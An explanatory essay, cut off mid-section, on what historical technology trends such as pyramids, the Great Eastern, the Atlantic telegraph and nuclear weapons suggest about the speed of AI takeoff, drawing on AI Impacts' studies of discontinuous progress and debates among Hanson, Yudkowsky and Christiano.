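# Historical technology growth as evidence about AI takeoff

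## What takeoff means and how history is used to predict it

AI *takeoff* means the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or in which its effects on the world become very large. People disagree about how long that period will last and how much warning there will be. Since no one has observed a complete takeoff, much of the argument draws on the history of ships, buildings and bridges, the steam engine, machine tools, computer chips, and the world economy.

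The argument goes back at least to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it publicly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts the dispute. Hanson expected something like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, with many people improving many technologies over decades. Yudkowsky expected the change to take between a few hours and a few years, partly because AI would itself be able to build better AI. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, though he still put the chance of a fast one at about one in three.

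### Slow and fast takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano uses economic output instead. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and fast otherwise.

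World output now grows about 2.8 percent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. So even a "slow" takeoff involves growth nearly seven times today's rate. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. The forecaster Tom Davidson, whose model the essay discusses, expected about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

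AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, applied the test to the past in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). It searched estimates of world output for any doubling that came without an earlier doubling at most four times as long. It found two candidates, both before 3000 BC, where the records are thin.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that Christiano's measure can count a takeoff as fast even when AI improves gradually, because AI may at first be too small a part of the economy to move the total. Suppose AI accounts for 2 units of output out of 100 and grows tenfold every year, while the other 98 units grow by 3 percent a year. Total output goes from 100 to 121 after one year and to 304 after two. It more than doubles in the second year, with no four-year doubling beforehand, so this takeoff counts as fast even though the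 AI part grew at the same rate throughout. For this sort of reason, Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* separates a takeoff of capabilities from a takeoff of impact.

### Jumps, acceleration and feedback loops

People who say that AI progress will "explode" may have any of several claims in mind, and the historical evidence for each is different.

A *discontinuity* is a single advance far above the past trend, and its size is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a commuter finds short cuts that take one minute off the trip each year, and then buys a bicycle that takes off twenty, the bicycle is a jump of twenty years. Afterwards the commuter may well go back to saving a minute a year. *Discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts' study of old technologies, classes jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate discontinuities.

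An *acceleration* is a lasting rise in the proportional growth rate, with or without a discontinuity. When a bank raises the interest rate on a savings account from 2 to 4 percent, the balance does not jump that day, but it now doubles in about 18 years instead of 35. A balance that rises by the same sum every year has a falling proportional growth rate, so it is not accelerating.

A *feedback loop* is a process whose output helps improve the process itself. For example, a child who reads well reads more, and reading more makes the child a better reader. A feedback loop does not necessarily make growth accelerate. The child's progress may slow once the common words are familiar, and compound interest at a fixed rate increases a balance by the same percentage each year. Growth can also accelerate for reasons outside any loop, such as a government tripling a research budget. Evidence that machine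 tools helped to make better machine tools therefore establishes a feedback loop, but more evidence is needed to show that the loop raised the growth rate.

By December 2026 AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. At Google, AI generated 75 percent of new code in April, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, though it did none of the measured work entirely on its own, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). AI is therefore already part of a feedback loop in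 which it helps develop AI, but these shares don't measure how much the loop speeds up research. In August Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the pace of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

### Four shapes of growth

Most of the historical arguments are essentially claims about the shape of a curve. Let $y$ be the quantity of interest, such as ship speed or economic output, and let $t$ be time in years.

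*Linear* growth adds the same amount each year ($dy/dt = a$). *Exponential* growth adds the same proportion each year ($dy/dt = ky$), so its doubling time is constant.

In *hyperbolic* growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. The simplest equation is $dy/dt = ky^2$, where the proportional growth rate, $ky$, rises with $y$. From a starting value $y_0$, the solution is $y = y_0/(1 - ky_0t)$, which reaches infinity at the finite date $t = 1/(ky_0)$.

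An *S-curve* rises steeply and then flattens towards a ceiling $L$. The standard version, the logistic curve, has the equation $dy/dt = ky(1 - y/L)$. The factor in brackets approaches zero as $y$ nears $L$.

In the table all four curves start at 1 and grow at first by 0.1 a year. (That makes $k$ equal to 0.1 for the exponential and the hyperbola, and 0.125 for the S-curve, which has a ceiling of 5.)

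| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10.00 | 2.18 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 7.39 | infinite at year 10 | 3.76 |
| 40 | 5.00 | 54.60 | – | 4.87 |

After two years, the highest and lowest values in the table differ by about 4 percent, which is less than the error in most historical series. After nine years, the hyperbola is four times as high as anything else in the table, and a year later it is undefined. Its doublings take 5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on, so infinitely many fit into ten years. No real quantity reaches infinity, so anyone who fits a hyperbola to the past must expect growth to depart from the curve before the final date, and the interesting question is how far growth gets before that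 happens.

A hyperbola of this kind also doubles in four years, then in two, before it doubles in one. It is therefore a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, however fast growth becomes at the end.

### Why early data do not settle the shape

S-curves are hard to forecast because, while $y$ is small beside $L$, the factor $(1 - y/L)$ is close to 1 and the equation is almost exactly the exponential one. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that early observations therefore provide a lot of information about the growth rate and almost none about the ceiling. The paper constructs a family of curves that grow exactly exponentially up to half their ceiling and slow down only after that. A curve with a ceiling of 10 and a curve with a ceiling of 1,000 coincide until both reach 5, so even infinitely many perfect measurements from before that point could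 not distinguish them.

S-curves fitted to noisy real-world data tend to put the turning point too close to the date of the forecast. Sandberg and colleagues' main example is oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later papers kept predicting that the peak was about to arrive while production continued to rise.

Something similar has happened with AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of software task (measured by how long it takes a human) that the model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts GPT-4's time horizon at about 4 minutes. METR found that the horizon had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling roughly every seven months. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*,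 fitted an S-curve to 15 frontier models from the same data and put its midpoint at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. The S-curve fitted the data more closely than METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues warn that the two fits minimised different kinds of error and that data alone cannot rule out either shape.

Later models count against that particular S-curve, which put the midpoint in June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. The best Claude model in early 2025 managed tasks of about an hour and a half, so a June midpoint implies a ceiling of a few hours. A year later, by Anthropic's account, Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks. This does not establish that the exponential will last, and Anthropic allows that its trends may turn out to be S-curves that bend later.

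Ge and colleagues prove a result that is also relevant to older technologies. Suppose overall performance is the product of several component technologies, each following its own S-curve, with the midpoints spread out in time. The product then grows exponentially at first, grows at a declining proportional rate as successive components level off, and goes flat only after the last midpoint. So even if every type of engine followed an S-curve, that would not establish a limit for engines in general. The limit depends on whether another component is on its way, which can't be inferred from the curve so far.

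### Reference classes, outside view and inside view

A forecaster who cannot predict the future from the curve needs other knowledge. An *inside view* is a forecast from a model of how the particular thing works. For example, a family planning a new kitchen might list the jobs, add up the days and arrive at six weeks. They could also ask ten neighbours how long their kitchens took and hear that most needed four months. This is an *outside view*, a forecast from the record of similar cases. The neighbours' kitchens are the *reference class*, the set of past cases that supplies a base rate for the new one.

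Yudkowsky's case for fast takeoff is mostly an inside view. The number of transistors that fit on a chip once doubled about every year and a half. He believes that interval reflects how fast human engineers think, so he sees no reason for it to stay the same if machines that think a million times faster do the engineering. Christiano leans more on the outside view, arguing that most technologies had weaker versions first and that their effects built up gradually.

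An outside view of AI depends on which reference class is chosen. Takeoff should be slow if AI is an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution, but fast if it is an evolutionary step like the one from chimpanzees to humans. Past inventions also give conflicting precedents, since the computer took decades to become useful while the atomic bomb went from impossible to city-destroying in a day. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* uses an old name for trading such comparisons, "reference class tennis", and gives a deliberately absurd example in which AI will be slow because it lives in a hard case, like a turtle. The essay also objects, with some justification, that Yudkowsky argues for reasoning about mechanisms instead of analogies but keeps returning to the chimpanzee analogy.

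The turtle is a bad comparison because a shell on a computer has no effect on the pace of research. A past case deserves weight when it shares with AI the feature that produced the outcome, and identifying that feature requires some model of how the case worked. The outside view therefore always depends partly on the inside view. How a reference class was chosen also matters. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats the frequency it found only as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

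### What people take from history

The most common use of history in this debate is as a base rate for jumps. A researcher collects many technologies, works out how often progress leapt far ahead of its trend, and applies that frequency to AI. On this basis AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing reason to expect a large jump in AI beyond the "extremely low base rate for all technologies", while calling the question open. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.)

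Even if jumps are rare, growth could still become rapid, because a feedback loop can raise the growth rate without any single jump. Researchers therefore also look for past cases in which a product helped to make more or better versions of itself, such as steam engines, machine tools and the world economy. They examine whether each round came faster than the one before and, if the loop stopped, what stopped it.

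Other writers look to history for precedents for slow spread. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI soon but expect it to transform the world slowly. She suggests measuring takeoff by how much progress fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make in one calendar year once AI can do all of their intellectual work, counted in years of progress at the old human pace. On a fast view, a feedback loop in software alone produces vastly superhuman AI within months, and centuries' worth of progress in physical technology follows soon after. On a slow view, the loop must also run through factories and chip plants, and reaching the same world takes some years. Cotra thinks many sceptics expect AI to speed up research only modestly, or merely to maintain its present pace where it would otherwise have stagnated.

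Evidence about slow adoption bears most directly on that last position. It is weaker evidence about what happens inside an AI laboratory, where the people who build a new model are also its first users and can use it to develop the next one without anyone else's permission.

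## Sudden jumps in the history of ships, structures and weapons

Estimating a base rate for sudden jumps requires a list of past technologies and a rule for deciding which of them jumped. AI Impacts worked on both between 2015 and 2020. It compiled 38 trends, from the height of the tallest building to American deaths from syphilis, and found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of where its past rate would have put it.

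### How the researchers measured a jump

The work began with about ninety suggestions. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they came from a Facebook question, a Quora question, private conversations, a bounty for readers, and image searches for graphs with abrupt steps. The researchers then looked for something to measure and for data on it. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, they could have used the pounds of cotton a worker cleaned in a day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth of cotton, or the number of injuries. They left out measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. About fifty suggestions have not yet been fully investigated, and many were dropped because nobody could find data.

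The researchers then estimated how fast the record had been rising before each data point. They treated the past trend as linear or exponential, favouring exponential when in doubt, and used the average rate between two chosen points instead of a line of best fit. When progress seemed to have sped up, they generally waited for two fast advances in a row before starting a new trend.

The past rate turns a jump into years. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. At the old rate the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years, and only five have passed, so the machine is 95 years early. In general, if a record goes from $y_0$ to $y_1$ in $\Delta t$ years, the size of the jump is

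$$D = \frac{y_1 - y_0}{r} - \Delta t \quad \text{(linear)}, \qquad D = \frac{\ln(y_1/y_0)}{g} - \Delta t \quad \text{(exponential)},$$

where $r$ is the past yearly increase in units and $g$ is the past proportional growth rate. Two units a year on a base of 600 is a growth rate of a third of a percent. If the researchers had called the trend exponential, the same machine would have been about 81 years early.

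Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, a record that stands still for a century and then makes up all the missing progress at once scores zero. Dividing by the past rate has a bigger effect, because when that rate is very low, even a trivial advance counts as centuries of progress. In 1876 Rouen Cathedral became the tallest freestanding structure then in existence, at 151 metres. It was only 3.7 metres taller than the church of St Nikolai in Hamburg, but it scores 307 years because the researchers compared it with an average rise of about 1.2 centimetres a year since 10,000 BC.

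To deal with cases like this, a researcher also judged whether each jump was a clear departure from an established trend. AI Impacts calls such jumps *robust*, and Rouen Cathedral's is not one of them. If the earlier data are sparse or don't fit any consistent curve, a new point that misses the extrapolated line isn't very surprising, and the jump isn't robust however large it is in years.

### Ten clear breaks in 38 trends

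The researchers found 88 jumps of ten years or more, 39 of them of a century or more. All 88 came from 20 of the 38 trends. One event can move several trends at once (the Pyramid of Djoser appears in three different records of height), so only 63 separate events lie behind the 88 jumps. Just 20 of the jumps were robust, and 14 were both robust and longer than a century. Ten events produced those 14:

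| Event | Year | Record | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | about 9,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
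| First non-stop Atlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, New York | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| R-7, a Soviet long-range missile | 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | 1987 | Warmest superconductor (a material without electrical resistance) | 140 |

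Five more events caused robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. The other 48 departed from the researchers' best guess at a trend, but the trend was too uncertain to extrapolate with much confidence.

### Pyramids, towers and bridges

At 62.5 metres, the Pyramid of Djoser was almost five times as tall as any earlier structure, which put it 9,000 years ahead of the previous trend. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), an account of the findings by one of the project's main researchers, explains that the figure is so large because the tallest structures had taken seven thousand years to go from five metres to thirteen. At that rate, almost any large building would have been thousands of years early. The 9,000-year figure assumes exponential growth, and a straight line through the same points would make it more than 35,000. Neither figure shows much more than that progress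 had been very slow and then sped up.

Four more pyramids broke the record over roughly the next century, the last standing 146.5 metres high. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* scores the second in the series, at Meidum, as a jump equal to about 1,000 years of progress, but Grace doesn't count it as a clear break because the trend after Djoser was so uncertain. The record then stood for almost four millennia, until Lincoln Cathedral broke it in 1311. The Eiffel Tower, in 1889, was the first structure to beat the tallest pyramid by more than 20 percent. Anyone who had extrapolated from the pyramid century would have predicted far faster growth than occurred.

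The Eiffel Tower, 300 metres tall, is roughly 10,000 years ahead of trend among the tallest structures ever built, but only 54 years ahead among freestanding structures that existed at the time. Lincoln's spire reached 160 metres in 1311 and nothing passed it until the Washington Monument, at 169.3 metres, in 1884, so the all-time record hardly moved for almost six centuries. The record for structures still standing fell when tall spires were damaged and not replaced. Builders then raised it from 147.3 metres in 1874 to 169.3 metres in 1884, or 2.2 metres a year. At that rate, the Eiffel Tower's extra 130.7 metres would have taken 59 years, but they took five. A reasonable change in the definition of the record therefore shrinks the jump by a factor of nearly two hundred. The tower is not among the ten clear breaks of over a century.

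The George Washington Bridge opened in 1931 with a main span (the longest stretch between two supports) of 3,501 feet, nearly double the 1,850-foot record set two years earlier. The record had risen by about 12 feet a year since 1826, so the bridge was 132 years ahead of that trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* lists seven other jumps of more than ten years, including one of 2,230 years for the Chakzam Bridge of 1430. Only five of the eight jumps remained under every straight-line trend the researchers tried. Grace considers only the George Washington Bridge clearly outside the earlier pattern. It crosses an unusually valuable stretch of water, and its engineers used a new theory of bridge design that let them omit the usual stiffening trusses, but Grace isn't sure that either fact explains the jump.

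### The telegraph and the atomic bomb

Until 1858 the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took more than a week. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures the average speed of a 140-character message, and on this measure the first telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend set by ships. But the cable took over 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message from Queen Victoria, and it failed after about six weeks. Grace calculates that a ship would still have been faster for any message of more than about 1,400 words, so there may have been no progress for long messages.

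The 1866 cable lasted, and in absolute terms it was a far bigger advance. The first cable had raised the average speed from about 14 knots to 455, and the second raised it to about 35,000. Yet the second cable counts as only 1,335 years of progress, because the first had already steepened the trend it was measured against. Ranking jumps by years of progress therefore doesn't rank them by importance, or even by how much the technology improved.

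Nuclear weapons are the example of a sudden jump that people mention most readily. Over roughly a thousand years before 1945, the best explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts them around 7,000 years ahead of an exponential trend, and more than 3,000 years ahead of each of the other trends tested. By 1960 the ratio to TNT had reached five million, according to Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015).

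AI Impacts concludes that nuclear weapons may not have improved explosive power per dollar at all. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. In 1946, making one more atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole Manhattan Project is spread over the nine bombs that existed by then. The evidence is weak, and the comparison slightly favors TNT, because its price covers only the explosive and not the rest of the weapon. The essay *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* also puts the two at comparable costs during the war. But it estimates that by 1950, with the development cost spread over more than a hundred weapons, nuclear bombing was about ten times cheaper than firebombing. If that is right, the change in cost took about five years, which is fast but far more gradual than a jump of several millennia in a single day.

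### Smooth trends and changes of pace

Eighteen of the 38 trends had no jump equal to even ten years' worth of progress. The energy of particle accelerators, for instance, grew steadily, as did the total capacity of the cables under the Atlantic.

Some famous inventions produced no clear jump in the data. Penicillin made syphilis treatment much less unpleasant, but American syphilis deaths fell most steeply slightly before doctors could have been using it widely. Whitney's 1793 gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton cleaning, but Grace considers the trend too noisy for this to be a clear break. Two obscure gins from earlier in the century seem to have made much larger jumps, though they may only appear to because nobody has found records of the machines in between.

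Two of the smooth trends come from the earlier history of AI. A Swedish association has rated chess programs since 1984 by playing them against one another, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump of ten years between then and 2018. The largest jump was four years, in 2008, partly because the association introduced faster computers. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so chess programs passed the best human players during a period of steady progress.

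The other case is AlexNet, a neural network that entered the annual ImageNet competition for labelling pictures in 2012. It got 16.4 percent of the images wrong, while every other program in the competition's first three years got at least 25 percent wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it only three years ahead of the earlier trend when measured by the error rate, four by its logarithm, and six by its reciprocal. But that trend was just two years old, so nobody could have said in 2012 what it was. This made a robust jump more or less impossible, so the case is very weak evidence that AI progress is smooth.

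Changes in growth rates may be more relevant to takeoff than the jumps themselves. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The printing press produced no clear jump in the number of books, whose trend was noisy, but the time book production took to double fell from 104 years to 43. Grace describes the link between jumps and changes of pace as a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds, a jump is some evidence of further fast progress, although the pyramids are a clear example of a jump that soon led to a standstill.

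### The *Great Eastern* and the ship-size singularity

Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. At its launch in 1858 it was 692 feet long and about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with the Royal Navy's largest warships, for lack of a long data series on ships in general. This is a sensible substitute because three years earlier the largest ship of any kind, the liner *Persia*, was only about 4 percent larger than the largest warship.

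The comparison uses an old English measure of tonnage based on a ship's length and width. Between 1637 and 1855, the largest warship's tonnage grew from 1,522 to 3,853, or about 0.43 percent a year. The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons, nearly six times as much. At 0.43 percent a year, that increase would have taken 419 years. The ship came only three years after 1855, so it was 416 years ahead of the trend. By displacement (the weight of water a ship pushes aside), it was 407 years ahead.

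However, warship tonnage doesn't fit an exponential well, because its growth kept speeding up. When the researchers treated the growth as linear until 1804 and exponential after that, eleven warships reached their tonnage more than ten years before the trend predicted. The iron-hulled HMS *Warrior* of 1860 was the furthest ahead, at 77 years. With so many ships ahead of the trend, the trend was probably a poor fit.

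A hyperbola fits much better. The researchers noticed that if $T$ is tonnage and $t$ is time, the quantity $1/T^3$ falls along a roughly straight line:

$$\frac{1}{T^3} = a - bt.$$

When the right-hand side reaches zero, $T$ is infinite. Differentiating gives $dT/dt = (b/3)\,T^4$, so the proportional growth rate is proportional to the cube of the ship's size, and doubling the size multiplies the rate by eight. Growth accelerates more sharply than in the simple hyperbola, where $dy/dt = ky^2$. A line through the warships of 1637 and 1855 reaches zero in about 1869.

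On this curve no warship is more than ten years early, and the *Great Eastern* is early by only 11 years in tonnage and 13 in displacement. For tonnage, the curve was about 14 years from reaching infinity in 1855. The *Great Eastern* was so large that the curve would have reached its tonnage almost at the end of those 14 years. Three of them had passed by 1858, which leaves 11, so even an infinitely large ship that year would have been only about 11 years early.

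The hyperbola fits the warships well, and measured against it, none of them is a jump. It explains the *Great Eastern* only weakly, because so close to its final date the curve allows for almost any size. The researchers chose the cube because it made the old data line up, and they don't know why ship size should have followed such a curve. The curve also soon failed. It implied infinite tonnage by 1869, but HMS *Inflexible*, the last warship in the series, measured 8,946 tons in 1876.

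Other civilian ships were also slow to match the *Great Eastern*'s size. It remained the longest ship until the *Oceanic* of 1899 and the largest by gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume, until the *Celtic* of 1901. The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* gives the *City of Paris* of 1889 as 10,499 gross tons, against 18,915 for the *Great Eastern* three decades earlier. A report from the time of the *Celtic*'s arrival, in the archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes, gives the ship's displacement as 36,700 tons. The *Great Eastern* had displaced 32,160 tons, so the record rose by 14 percent in more than forty years.

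Ship sizes at first fell short of the hyperbola, but the exponential predicted later growth no better. At 0.43 percent a year, ships would take about 160 years to double in size, but liners roughly tripled in gross tonnage in the 18 years between the *City of Paris* in 1889 and the *Mauretania* in 1907.

Part of the explanation is that the *Great Eastern* was a financial disaster, built well before shipowners had a use for a ship like it. Its American venture took in $120,000 when the company had expected $700,000, it never filled its holds, and its owners sold it in 1864. It then laid the second Atlantic telegraph cable. *Brunel's SS Great Eastern* (Ramold 2023) describes it as an engineering feat and an economic failure whose concept had to wait another forty years.

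A separate study by Nuño Sempere, *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, used the lengths of passenger ships and found a jump of about 40 years, a tenth of AI Impacts' figure. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. A ship with six times the volume and the same proportions is only 1.8 times as long, so the *Great Eastern* stands out less in length than in tonnage. Sempere also counted the years until another ship caught up, whereas AI Impacts counted the years the old trend would have needed to reach the ship's size. Both studies found that the ship was an outlier, but how many years early it was depends on the method.

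The same study finds a similar sensitivity in record times for travelling round the world. A 1931 record by aircraft was 11 years ahead of trend if the time is assumed to fall by the same number of days each year, and about 40 years ahead if it is assumed to fall by the same proportion.

### What the sample permits

The researchers found a large robust jump in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 percent. They picked trends that looked likely to jump, so this percentage is only a loose upper bound for other technologies. They also studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in the rest.

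In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere sought a fairer sample by examining 50 technologies that nobody had picked for their jumps. Twelve seemed to have "big" discontinuities. Sempere guessed that about a third of these would prove large and robust on further study, similar to the proportion at AI Impacts, where ten of the 29 events with century-long jumps were robust. That would leave four technologies in 50, or 8 percent, and Sempere suspected that even this was too high. The estimate depends heavily on the guess of one third, and a technology is not the same unit as a trend. Still, one would expect a rate several times lower than 32 percent after removing the selection.

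Much of the data comes from Wikipedia, and the researchers verified only some of it. Most of the jumps date from after 1800, which may reflect faster progress or just better records. One researcher judged which jumps were robust. Grace expects many small errors but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events. That seems fair for the atomic bomb and the telegraph, whose jumps were too large for any plausible trend to explain. The Pyramid of Djoser is less certain because its trend is based on a handful of very old data points.

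Grace came to think that large jumps were "more common than I thought previously", though still not that common. The team had taken its difficulty finding good examples as a sign that large jumps were rare, but then found many jumps in places where it wasn't looking for them. This somewhat weakens the judgement in AI Impacts' discussion of AGI that the base rate of large jumps "appears to be low".

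The base rate of large robust jumps also depends on whether it is measured by time, by new records or by share of progress. The average trend had a 0.1 percent chance of such a jump per year, or about 1 percent per decade, and a 1.4 percent chance per new record. But these jumps made up 14 percent of all the progress in the average trend. The yearly figure is low partly because it includes thousands of years in which very little happened. If AI progresses a great deal in a short time, forecasts based on the yearly figure will probably underestimate the chance of a jump, and the share of progress is the better starting point.

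## What records of size and speed measure

Records measure technology only indirectly. The height of the world's tallest building depends on what engineers know how to build, but also on land prices, the money available and the ambition of whoever is paying. Rick Korzekwa, one of the AI Impacts researchers, concluded from the height data that building height had hardly tracked the underlying technology. In Korzekwa's view, many records for buildings and ships fell mainly because someone with the means wanted to build something huge, and the materials and methods already existed. If so, jumps in these records are weak evidence about how suddenly technical ability can rise.

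### Money, demand and ambition

Skyscrapers are the best place to check this, because economists have studied what determines their height. Ahlfeldt and Barr (2021), in *The Economics of Skyscrapers*, start from a developer who wants to make a profit. Floor space costs more to build the taller the building is, while tenants pay only slightly more for higher floors. The developer stops where another floor would cost more than it earns, which gives a most profitable height of

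$$H = \left(\frac{a}{c\,(1+\theta)}\right)^{1/(\theta-\omega)}.$$

Here $a$ is the level of rents and $c$ is the cost of a unit of floor space in a one-storey building. The exponents $\theta$ and $\omega$ measure how fast costs and rents rise with height. Rents and basic building costs enter only as the ratio $a/c$, so a 10 percent rise in rents has the same effect as a 9 percent fall in costs. Ahlfeldt and Barr estimate $\theta$ at 0.25 for tall commercial buildings and $\omega$ at 0.033 for commercial rents in New York. With those values, either change makes the most profitable building about 55 percent taller. A tower's height alone therefore doesn't show whether engineering improved or tenants became richer.

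The historical record contains both effects. The tallest building completed each year has grown by about 1.3 percent a year since 1900, in waves that coincide with economic booms and with new techniques such as the steel frame, the electric lift and computer-aided structural design. But after the Empire State Building opened in 1931, the tallest new buildings did not approach the heights of the late 1920s until the 1950s, because the Depression and the war had removed the demand, though engineers still knew how to build them. Korzekwa's remark seems too strong for skyscrapers, where cheaper construction clearly mattered over the century, but it fits the four millennia after the pyramids well.

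Ambition is harder to measure. Barr (2012), in *Skyscraper Height*, models developers who want social status as well as profit, and finds evidence that New York developers competed for height, more so in booms. Ahlfeldt and Barr think buildings made taller by such competition are exceptions. In most cities, though clearly not in Dubai, the height of the second-tallest building predicts that of the tallest quite well. Even the Empire State Building, known for losing money, returned 5.4 percent a year above the risk-free rate over its first eight decades, compared with 4.3 percent for the stock market. However, a list of world records consists of extreme cases, where one would expect to find the exceptions.

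The Paris Gun of 1918 is probably one of them. It fired shells 25 miles up, when the previous record Grace found was about one mile. The German army wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and accepted a small shell, a barrel that needed frequent replacement, and accuracy good enough only to hit a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time without being worth building. If so, the jump marks when an army wanted to fire that high, and the ability to do so may have grown gradually over the preceding decades.

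A shortage of money can also delay a record. Eight years passed between the first Atlantic telegraph cable and the second, mostly for lack of support. The promoter, Cyrus Field, could not raise the capital until 1864. Heavy spending can bring a record sooner, as it did in the Manhattan Project. The project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before, and the money paid for a new technique as well as a larger quantity of an old one.

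### Features and purposes

Some measures are closer than others to what people want from a technology. AI Impacts sorted its trends on this basis. A *feature* is a good quality that falls well short of the whole purpose, such as the size of a ship. A *performance proxy* approximates the purpose, such as the cotton a worker can clean in a day. A *value proxy* also takes account of cost, such as the real price of books. The researchers separately distinguished products from technical quantities, whole industries and society at large. Most trends fell into three of the resulting combinations:

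| Kind of measure | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more | Jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 11 | 4.6 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Product performance proxy | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| All other kinds | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

The counts include jumps that were not robust, but the pattern is still what one would expect if builders can greatly improve one feature by giving up others. The Paris Gun's builders gave up accuracy and destructive power to gain altitude, and a measure of the gun's overall military usefulness would not have jumped as much.

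Six performance proxies are a small sample, though. If a quarter of all such trends contained a large jump, a sample of six would still include none of them about 18 percent of the time. The contrast with product features is more informative than the lack of large jumps among the proxies alone. If the eleven large-jump trends were distributed at random among the 22 trends in these two groups, the chance that all eleven would be product features is about 1 in 160.

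That calculation wrongly treats the trends as independent, since four of them measure the heights of structures. The count of zero also depends on leaving out two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, that look more than a thousand years ahead of trend. Counting cotton cleaning as a trend with a large jump would change the odds from 1 in 160 to about 1 in 23.

Good data on usefulness are also scarce, while size and height are easy to look up. Grace notes that for some of the measures, it was clear from the outset that a jump would be hard to find even if there had been one. So the table gives some reason to expect fewer jumps in measures of overall performance, but it doesn't give a rate that can be applied to AI.

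### How a threshold turns steady progress into a jump

Four of the ten clear breaks are in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Grace's explanation is that even a fast vehicle doesn't count unless it can cross the ocean, so the record depends on range as well as speed.

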